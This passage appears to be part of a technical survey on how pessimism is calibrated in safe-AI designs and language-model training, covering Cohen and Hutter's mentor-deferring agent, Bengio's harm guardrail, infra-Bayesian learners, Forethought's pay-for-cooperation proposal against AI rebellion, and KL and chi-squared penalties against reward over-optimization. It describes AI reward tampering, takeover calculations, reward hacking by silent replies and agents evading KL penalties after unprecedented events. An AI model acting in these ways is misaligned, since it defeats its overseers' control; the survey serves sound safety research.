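Suppose the agent considers only loss rates of 5% and 10%, but the true rate is 30%. The project is worth 1, but an ordinary Bayesian agent would settle on the 10% model and back the project forever, expecting 7. Under Lanzani's rule, the misfit grows by about 0.154 per attempt. If the agent keeps backing the project with $c=1$, the price falls to about 6.5, which is below the threshold of 13.7, so the agent switches to the safe option. The safe option pays exactly what the models predict, so the average misfit declines and the agent eventually tries the project again. In the long run, it backs the project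 about 47% of the time and earns 1.53 per round. With $c=0.1$, it backs the project about 5% of the time and earns 1.95 per round.

Lanzani proves that such cycles can occur in general, and uses them to explain why central banks have alternated between cautious and aggressive policies. When the agent does settle on one action and its models are wrong, the rule for adjusting concern determines which criterion its behaviour approaches:

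| How fast concern responds to misfit | Criterion in the long run |
|---|---|
| More slowly than $\mathrm{LLR}_t/t$ | Expected utility under the best-fitting models |
| In proportion to $\mathrm{LLR}_t/t$ | Robust control around the best-fitting models |
| Faster than $\mathrm{LLR}_t/t$ | Maximin over every distribution that the models do not rule out |

Lanzani also gives a reason to prefer the proportional rule. For any decision problem and any small tolerance, some value of $c$ ensures that the agent's long-run average payoff falls below its best guaranteed payoff by no more than that tolerance. If its models are nearly right, the agent also does about as well as an ordinary Bayesian agent is sure to do with correct models. No rule that is always slower or always faster in the long run achieves both in every problem.

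This determines how concern should change with the evidence, but the designer still has to choose $c$. A low value protects more against bad models but makes the agent less tolerant of slightly wrong ones. If the true loss rate is 12%, the project is worth 6.4, yet an agent with $c=0.01$ and the same two models backs it only about a third of the time.

For the loss of 20,000, the rule makes the agent bolder when it shouldn't. A record without such a loss fits models in which the loss is very rare, so $\kappa_t$ rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts if the models are otherwise accurate. Lanzani's safety guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the average over an unlimited future, and a finite number of catastrophes doesn't change that average. If the first large loss bankrupts the firm, the agent has no later attempts in which to use what it learned.

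## What do pessimistic designs for safe AI promise, and how is their pessimism set?

An agent that could be ruined by a single large loss needs protection against events that have never happened, including some its designers have not thought of. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent with a guarantee of this kind. The agent applies maximin to whole theories of how the world works, and a single number, β, determines how many of those theories it considers.

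### The agent and its mentor

The agent starts with a countable list of world-models. Each model gives the probability of every possible next observation and reward, given the action and everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent gives each model $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$ and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. If $\mathcal M_t^\beta$ is the resulting set and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, the agent follows

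$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi .$$

Suppose the project agent has three models, with loss probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and gives them weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At β = 0.9 it considers only the first two, under which the project is worth at least 4, so it backs the project. At β = 0.99 it also considers the third, under which the project is worth 1, so it takes the safe option. As the record grows, models that predict badly lose weight and drop out, so the set of models it considers can shrink even though β stays fixed.

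Since a pessimist rarely tries anything new, Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent can ask the mentor to choose the next action, and it learns a model of the mentor's behaviour from these choices. At each step it samples one world-model and one mentor-model from its posterior. It then calculates $X$, the value of following the mentor if both models are right, and $Y$, the pessimistic value of its own best policy. It defers to the mentor if $X>Y+Z$, where $Z$ is positive random noise, or if $Y=0$. For example, if $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2, an agent with $X=0.7$ and $Y=0.5$ has a 10% chance of deferring.

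Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's lists include the true world-model and the mentor's true policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, they prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is eventually at least the value of the mentor's, to within any margin, however small, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

A model can stay in the set only if it accurately predicts the results of the policies the agent follows. As long as the mentor's policy looks better under some plausible pair of models, the agent keeps deferring to the mentor occasionally and so keeps observing the results. Its pessimistic estimate of the mentor's policy therefore becomes accurate, and the agent can do at least as well as the mentor on its own.

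### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened. With $\mu$ as the true world-model, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except through an action that the mentor selects, is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

The proof relies on an imaginary world-model, $\mu_E$, that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the ratio of the prior weights, $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. Until $E$ happens, the two models predict every observation equally well, so updating on observations doesn't change the ratio of their weights.

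While $\mu_E$ is in the agent's set, any policy that would cause $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another policy, or defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. The model $\mu_E$ is sure to be in the set as long as its posterior weight exceeds $1-\beta$, because the other models' combined weight is then less than $\beta$. The weight of $\mu_E$ is $c_E$ times the weight of the true model $\mu$, so the protection can fail only if the weight of $\mu$ falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$. By Doob's martingale inequality, the probability that the weight of $\mu$ ever falls to a fraction $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$, which gives the bound.

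The denominator, $c_E\,w(\mu)$, is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. If that weight is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $(1-\beta)/10^{-6}\le0.01$, or β of at least 1 − 10⁻⁸. At β = 0.99 the formula gives −9,999, so it guarantees nothing.

One in a million may also be optimistic, because under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, it leaves about 20 bits to describe both the world and the event. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take all the actions at first, which could make the weight of $\mu$ quite large before the agent takes over. But this can't raise $c_E$, because $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ fit the mentor's record equally well. If describing the event alone takes 20 extra bits, the agent still needs a β of about 1 − 10⁻⁸ even when it is almost certain of everything else. The designer can't calculate $c_E$ for an event that nobody has thought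 of, and so must again choose β by judgement.

The theorem also requires the event to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect within their time and memory limits. It covers only the event's first occurrence, so it no longer applies once the mentor has caused the event.

Pessimism may also discourage an agent from tampering with its own rewards. Suppose reward is the number typed at a certain keyboard in one plausible model and the operators' satisfaction in another. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would value this action at the lower of their two estimates, which is presumably small because the operators would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter make this argument only informally and think such reassurances need more rigour.

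### What the guarantee costs

The proof applies whether or not $E$ is harmful, so the agent avoids being the first to cure a disease just as it avoids being the first to spread one. Even reaching its millionth step counts as an unprecedented event. Every action leads to that event, so if the corresponding $\mu_E$ is in the set, all policies have a worst-case value of zero and the agent lets its mentor act. Under a similar condition on complexity, the agent becomes ever less likely, as β approaches 1, to take any action that the mentor would never take in the same situation.

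The agent can still do better than the mentor by choosing well among the actions that the mentor sometimes takes. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, with a reward of 1, and tails, with a reward of 0.5, and so averages 0.75. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

This example also shows a limit of the safety guarantee. An outside observer who suspects a slight bias will eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will almost certainly not make the choice that takes the observer past 99%, so the mentor must make it, with an ordinary toss. But by then the agent's own choices have made the observer almost 99% sure. The theorem limits what the agent does unilaterally, but the agent can still make an event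 much more likely than it would have been under the mentor alone.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that such an agent would be useful in a complex world. An agent with almost no pessimism is close to optimal and should beat humans at most tasks, so unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism increases, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a human mentor. They say that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen, and that a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit such patterns.

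However, the safety theorem needs a level much higher than 99%. In the example above, the agent would be guaranteed to rely on a pattern only if the pattern's probability exceeded 1 − 10⁻⁸. This level is easier to reach than it looks when evidence is plentiful. If each observation is twice as likely when the pattern is real as when it isn't, an agent that starts from even odds needs 7 observations to become 99% sure and 27 to reach 1 − 10⁻⁸. But the agent can't gather such evidence about actions that nobody has tried, and a bolder agent might gain most from those actions.

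The performance results are also only asymptotic, so they do not bound how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor or how much it loses in the meantime. Cohen and Hutter point out that general regret bounds are impossible in worlds with traps, where one mistake can do permanent damage. They cite earlier work by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy that obtains a regret bound for an agent with an expert mentor, but it assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process and that the agent's finite set of models contains the true one.

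Computation is a further obstacle. If the list of world-models contained every computable one, it would be safe to assume that the true one is included, but no computer could find the posterior in general. Even with a short list, the paper's planning algorithm enumerates every possible future up to its horizon. With two actions, two observations, two rewards, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, there are more than $10^{414}$ futures. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is tractable only for very simple model classes, and hope that it will inspire practical approximations.

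### Vetoing actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

A designer can avoid penalizing harmless novelty by applying pessimism only to harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that may choose its actions in any way and a separate guardrail that blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold $C$.

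Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and put an action's probability of harm at 0.1%, 0.5% and 20%, respectively. The weighted average is about 1.2%, so an ordinary Bayesian guardrail with a threshold of 5% would allow the action. A guardrail that uses the most cautious plausible theory would block it, if a theory with a weight of 0.05 counts as plausible.

Another number, α, decides which theories the guardrail considers. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. At α = 0.1 it drops the third theory and allows the action, and at α = 0.01 it keeps the theory and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest harm probability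 among the kept theories never falls below the true one. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires α < 10⁻⁸, the same margin as in the example for Cohen and Hutter's agent.

They also prove a bound for independent observations that uses a single theory, the one with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. After enough data, this theory never underestimates the true probability of harm. The theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

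Experiments by Bengio and colleagues show how much reward an agent loses under each setting. The agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds, and an explosion ended the episode if any single reward exceeded a limit. The most rewarding machines were therefore also the most dangerous, so caution reduced reward by design. They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It did this even when the permitted probability of harm was fairly high, because the most cautious theory tended to overestimate the danger. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over theories, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

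The experiment had 1,024 equally weighted theories, so a 95% guarantee would have required an α below about 0.00005. Larger values gave a valid upper bound on harm more often than the theorem promised, but the high overall success rate came from the less dangerous actions. For actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

Even a guardrail with access to the true theory performed poorly when $C$ was 0.1, because a 10% risk per round adds up to 93% over 25 rounds. The designer therefore has to choose $C$ with the whole task in mind, as well as choosing α for the set of theories. Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first on their list of open problems, because simple theories that wrongly predict harm from an action can remain consistent with any amount of data.

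Bengio now leads the team behind *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents that paper as a safety case for an AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. The paper's guardrail withholds a prediction if giving it, rather than abstaining, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a threshold or more. Designers are meant to set this threshold low enough to allow for estimation errors. With a threshold of log 2, for example, the guardrail withholds any prediction that would at least double the odds of harm. It would allow the probability of harm to rise from one in a million to almost two in a million, or from 10% to nearly 18%.

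The paper acknowledges that abstaining can itself be risky, and that the threshold then needs a separate analysis. A system that acts instead of only predicting also needs a conservative default action. Doing nothing is not always a suitable default, as in the case of the robot standing still in a crowd.

### Learning which constraints the world obeys

These guarantees assume that one of the agent's theories is exactly right, which is hard to defend when the world contains people and other AIs as complex as the agent. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) proposes weakening this assumption by allowing a hypothesis to be a partial description of the world. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis gives a closed, convex set of probability distributions for each action, and the agent assumes the worst only about what the hypothesis leaves open.

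For example, a robot might know fairly precisely how objects move but know only some limits on what people will do. Brittany Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, explains that an agent can also merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones and keep a performance guarantee without modelling the details.

The agent has many such hypotheses and learns which to rely on. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, compare it with a planner who knows the true hypothesis $h^*$ but not which distributions an adversary will pick from it. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for action $x$ and outcome $y$, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most

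$$R_T=T\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb E_P[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\Big]$$

for the least favourable adversary.

Suppose one hypothesis is that the project's loss probability may vary unpredictably but always stays below 0.2, and another is that it stays below 0.4. A maximin planner backs the project under the first hypothesis, earning at least 4 per round, and takes the safe option under the second, earning 2. If the loss probability does stay below 0.2, an agent with low regret must earn nearly 4 per round, even though the looser hypothesis is also true. Appel and Kosoy show that such an agent does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis allows.

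The regret in their main examples grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. For repeated episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, their bound is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's results, these bounds are finite, but they apply to rounds or episodes that start afresh, so no mistake is permanent. The agent learns by trying actions itself, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent leaves new actions to its mentor.

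Kosoy's earlier paper, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), left open when such a learner could run efficiently, and the algorithm of Appel and Kosoy is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak give the first partial answer in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, with regret of order $\sqrt T$, when rewards are linear and each hypothesis consists of linear constraints on the average outcome. They also show that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them probably don't exist.

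The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent sets its pessimism by choosing how to group possibilities into hypotheses, rather than by setting a single β or radius. The agent assumes the worst case within a hypothesis, but it can learn which hypothesis holds. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working version and measured how much the choice of grouping can reduce performance.

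In the experiment, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent didn't know which was which. In a "safe" world there was no danger, but in a "risky" world the better machine occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether the world was risky, while ordinary Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

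| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The figures imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the dangerous machine had a 1% chance of a catastrophe per use. In a typical run in the mostly safe setting, the cautious agent used the worse machine in 99 of the 100 rounds, so it earned about 30 instead of 70. If a share $q$ of worlds is risky, an agent that always used the better machine would earn $70-1000q$ on average, so always using the worse machine would do better if $q$ is above 4%. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did at least as well as the infra-Bayesian one in both settings, so the case for caution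 depends on how likely the designer is to get the prior badly wrong.

The cautious agent stopped using the machine that could have shown it that most worlds were safe, so it never found out. If the designer had made "safe" and "risky" separate hypotheses and required low regret under each, the agent would have had to test the better machine. Testing could be worthwhile over many rounds, but it would also expose the agent to the loss of 1,000. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, and that their version handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change.

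### Caution about the AI's own resources

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a different kind of caution for AIs that might deliberately rebel. Developers would train AIs to be risk-averse about the resources the AIs themselves control, such as money and computing power, and then pay them to cooperate. A misaligned AI that cares little about vast wealth would prefer a probable modest payment to a less probable takeover.

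The recommended utility function for wealth $w$, in dollars, is

$$u(w)=1-e^{-aw},$$

where a higher $a$ means more risk aversion. Suppose an AI with $a=0.01$ thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that humans have a 51% chance of honouring a promised payment $x$. Even unlimited wealth has a utility of at most 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. The AI cooperates if $0.51(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5$, and a payment of $394 is enough. Spread over time with a discount rate of 10% a year, this is about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI would demand roughly half the universe.

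This utility function ranks gambles exactly as the previous section's criterion for misspecification does with a single structured model and $\kappa=1/a$. But Forethought applies the caution to the AI's own wealth, not to the results of its work, and therefore expects the AI to remain useful. An employer can choose a pay scheme that makes a risk-averse worker take risks on the employer's behalf, as hedge funds do with their traders.

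In the project example, the employer could pay an AI with $a=0.01$ about $69 if the project succeeds, about $46 for taking the safe option and nothing if the project fails. The AI's utility then rises in a straight line with the employer's payoff, so it backs the project whenever the expected payoff is above 2, as an ordinary planner would. This requires the employer to tell good results from bad ones, which is hard for some tasks, such as AI alignment research. Forethought suggests audits, debates between AIs and delayed payment for those cases.

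The designer has to choose $a$, but a wide range of values would work. If $a$ is too high, the AI prefers small, nearly certain thefts to larger, less certain wages. Offered a 99% chance of stealing $10 or a 51% chance of a $394 payment, it would steal if $a$ were above about 0.07. If $a$ is 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the AI is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but a payment of $3.94 million would still secure its cooperation. Forethought argues that this payment could be affordable if the AI is very capable. Cohen and Hutter's β has no such range, since even β = 0.99 gives no guarantee in the earlier example.

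The protection is also narrower. It works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If the AI in the example put its chance of success at 52%, and success would bring it vast wealth, no payment would be large enough. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be that confident and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first. Developers would also have to train the preference successfully, and the training might have side effects on the AI's character. If an AI is cautious only about its own wealth, and its pay makes it risk-neutral about its work, its caution adds no protection against honest mistakes. If its model of the world leaves out the loss of 20,000, it will back the project.

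## How is pessimism set in the training of today's language models?

Nobody can compute the idealized agents of the previous section at the scale of a language model, so developers use simpler kinds of pessimism, which mainly guard against errors in the reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, the optimizer's curse applies, and training for high scores also favors answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

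The effect of reward model errors is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every sound answer. The system then returns a flawed answer about 1% of the time with $n=10$ and 63% of the time with $n=1{,}000$. As $n$ grows, the average score keeps rising, but true quality typically improves for a while and then declines. The same happens when developers train the language model on the scores.

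### Ensembles of reward models

An early remedy was to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

$$\min_i R_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar R-c\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(R_i-\bar R)^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average score. Suppose all five reward models give one answer a 6, while another answer gets a 5 from four of them and a 15 from the fifth. The second answer has the higher average, 7, but its minimum is only 5. The variance of its scores is 16, so the second formula also prefers the first answer if $c$ is above 1/16.

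Taking the minimum of the five reward models' scores is maximin with those models as the uncertainty set. The imagined adversary can pick a different reward model for each answer, much as rectangularity lets it pick a different environment model at each state. The designer has no coefficient to choose, but the size of the set still depends on how many reward models they train and how much those models differ.

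Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, following an earlier study by Leo Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the language model 1.4 billion, which is small by today's standards. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, five-member ensembles raised the final gold score above that of a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither pessimistic rule showed any over-optimization up to $n=12{,}500$, but the plain average did with noisy labels.

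Training the language model on scores from ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original model eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to do this, which lowered performance significantly.

As in offline reinforcement learning, an ensemble misses errors that its members share. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on the same data from the same pretrained model, changing only the random seed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) notes that other researchers found ensembles more effective when each member had its own pretraining, which takes far more computation. To save computation, the paper instead gives the members a shared network with separate final layers, and it favors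 the minimum over a penalized average. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also criticizes the amount of memory and computation ensembles need, and seeks a way to estimate uncertainty with less.

### A KL penalty is a worst case over rewards

The penalty for moving away from the original model is the more common safeguard. Let $\pi_0$ be this *reference model*, $\pi$ the model in training and $r$ the reward model's score. For each prompt, developers maximize

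$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0).$$

Many papers write the weight $\eta$ as β, which has nothing to do with Cohen and Hutter's β. In earlier sections, the adversary paid a KL penalty for changing the model of the world. Here the agent pays it for changing its own behaviour, yet the result is still a form of maximin. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse this for many kinds of penalty. In the KL case,

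$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)=\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb E_\pi[r-\Delta],$$

where the adversary may subtract any function $\Delta$ from the reward as long as $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{\Delta/\eta}]\le1$.

The proof takes two steps. First, for any permitted $\Delta$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\frac{\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]}{\eta}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi_0e^{\Delta/\eta}}{\pi}\Big]\le\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{\Delta/\eta}]\le0,$$

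so the adversary can't lower the expected reward by more than $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$. Second, the choice $\Delta=\eta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ lowers it by exactly this amount, and the adversary may use it because $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\pi/\pi_0]=1$.

Raising the weight $\eta$ therefore enlarges the set of reward functions the agent guards against, and the agent is guaranteed at least the penalized score under every reward function in that set. If the reference model gives an answer with probability $p$, the adversary can lower that answer's reward by at most $\eta\log(1/p)$. For a one-in-a-million answer and a weight of 0.1, this is about 1.4 points. If the reward model overrates the answer by more than that, the true reward function is outside the set.

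### Why a chi-squared penalty is stricter

Developers usually know something about the reward model's average error on answers from the reference model, but little about its errors on rare answers. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error on reference answers. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the most that errors of this size can inflate the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C},\qquad C=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big].$$

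$C$ measures how poorly the reference model's answers cover the policy. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million, its $C$ is one million, while its KL divergence from the reference model is 13.8. The chi-squared divergence equals $C-1$, up to a constant factor, so penalizing it makes the agent cautious in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after the reward data. This penalty resembles those for poorly covered actions in offline reinforcement learning.

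Suppose a tenth of the reference model's answers to one prompt are truly better than the rest by 1 point. On another prompt, one answer in a thousand has a flaw that the reward model mistakenly gives an extra point. The table shows how often the best policy under each penalty gives the better answers and the flawed ones, where the chi-squared penalty is $\frac{\eta}{2}\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[(\pi/\pi_0-1)^2]$.

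| Penalty | Better answers, first prompt | Flawed answers, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | 10% | 0.1% |
| KL, weight 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| KL, weight 0.42 | 55% | 1.1% |
| Chi-squared, weight 0.1 | 100% | 1.1% |

A KL penalty can keep flawed answers as rare as the chi-squared penalty does, but only at a weight that also removes almost half of the better answers.

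In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO already has an implicit KL penalty, and adding the chi-squared term changes only one line of the objective. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with baseline summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

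| Weight | Passes through the data | Chi-squared version | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, a weight of 0.05 and one training pass, the difference is within the noise. The chi-squared version degrades much less when the weight is too low or training goes on too long, but it also got worse after four passes at the higher weight.

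Its theoretical guarantee requires a weight that depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and Huang and colleagues write that it is unclear how to find the ideal weight from data. A designer who doesn't know the ideal weight can make the weight proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n is now the number of comparisons, but gets a weaker guarantee. In their experiment, Huang and colleagues just tried two weights.

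### Pessimism at the moment of answering

In best-of-n sampling, the number of samples does two jobs. A larger $n$ finds better answers, while a smaller $n$ limits the damage from errors in the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two jobs by applying a chi-squared penalty after training, when the model answers a prompt. Their algorithm draws $N$ answers $y_i$ and finds the threshold $\ell$ at which

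$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\Big\{\frac{r(y_i)-\ell}{\eta},\,0\Big\}=1.$$

It then goes through the sampled answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and returns the first one it accepts. A high score makes an answer more likely to be returned but doesn't guarantee it.

With enough samples, the expected shortfall from a policy with coverage $C$ is, ignoring constants, at most

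$$\varepsilon\sqrt C+\eta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\eta}.$$

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Drawing still more answers does not weaken this guarantee, whereas the corresponding bound for best-of-n sampling eventually grows with $n$. The best weight is $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=4$, the best weight is 0.05 and the three terms add up to 0.6. A weight ten times too high or too low raises the total to 2.2. The designer usually knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$ for a given prompt.

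Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per question and scored them with four reward models. The table shows the relative change in Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (harder problems), compared with taking a single answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
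| GEMMA-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

Pessimism turned a loss into a gain with OASST, the smallest reward model. With ARMO-RM, the largest, it lost about ten points on GSM8K, well outside the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method can be overly conservative when the reward model already scores answers too low. These results use the weight that performed best on each task, which a designer can find only by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones.

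### Guarding against a change in preferences

Even a reward model that predicts its raters' preferences perfectly may mispredict other people's. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies distributionally robust optimization to this problem by training on the worst case in a KL or Wasserstein ball around the preference data. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this with robust control, where the transition probabilities shift instead of the preferences.

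Suppose 10% of the raters like detailed answers and the rest like short ones, but half of the eventual users like detail. If the comparisons are otherwise alike, a KL ball needs a radius of about 0.51 to include these users. A designer who doesn't know who the users will be has no statistical basis for choosing that radius.

The adversary gives more weight to comparisons that the model predicts badly. Some of these come from people with unusual tastes and others are mistakes, and a larger radius increases the weight on both. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that labels can be systematically wrong, that the distance used to define a Wasserstein ball may not match what people consider similar, and that conservatism can lower average usefulness.

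### When the reference model is only a prediction

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all cutting-edge language models at the time were trained with a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model trained to predict text. Such a penalty protects people only if the reference model is itself safe. Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty becomes unreliable as agents grow more capable.

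Suppose trusted people never take an action, but the predictive model gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule it out. An agent that matches the model, taking the action 1% of the time, has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people. A careful predictor assigns some probability to many such actions, especially in new situations.

The main theorem applies to an ideal Bayesian predictor that gives weight to every computable model, with more for shorter programs. Each model has a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then acts to get high reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant's program is only slightly longer, so its weight stays a fixed fraction of the original's however much data arrive. Cohen and Hutter used a similar construction to keep their agent cautious. Here, it lets an agent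 wait for the event and then switch to a nearly reward-maximizing policy with only a small, one-time KL penalty, even if the people whose behaviour the predictor learned would never act that way.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The agents learned to say almost nothing, because the student then also said nothing and the sentiment model scored empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of their divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added little divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo judged Mixtral's teaching better than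 the 10-nat agents' in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents' in 89%.

In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose, although the divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence. The experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing policies are generally simple, and the empty replies were harmless.

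A KL budget of 10 nats is loose even if the reference model is perfectly accurate, because it allows an agent to raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome to just over 50%. Best-of-n sampling with $n=12{,}500$ uses about 8.4 nats, but it can't multiply any outcome's probability by more than 12,500, so the same outcome would stay below 1 in 80,000. A KL budget alone doesn't impose this limit on a trained agent.

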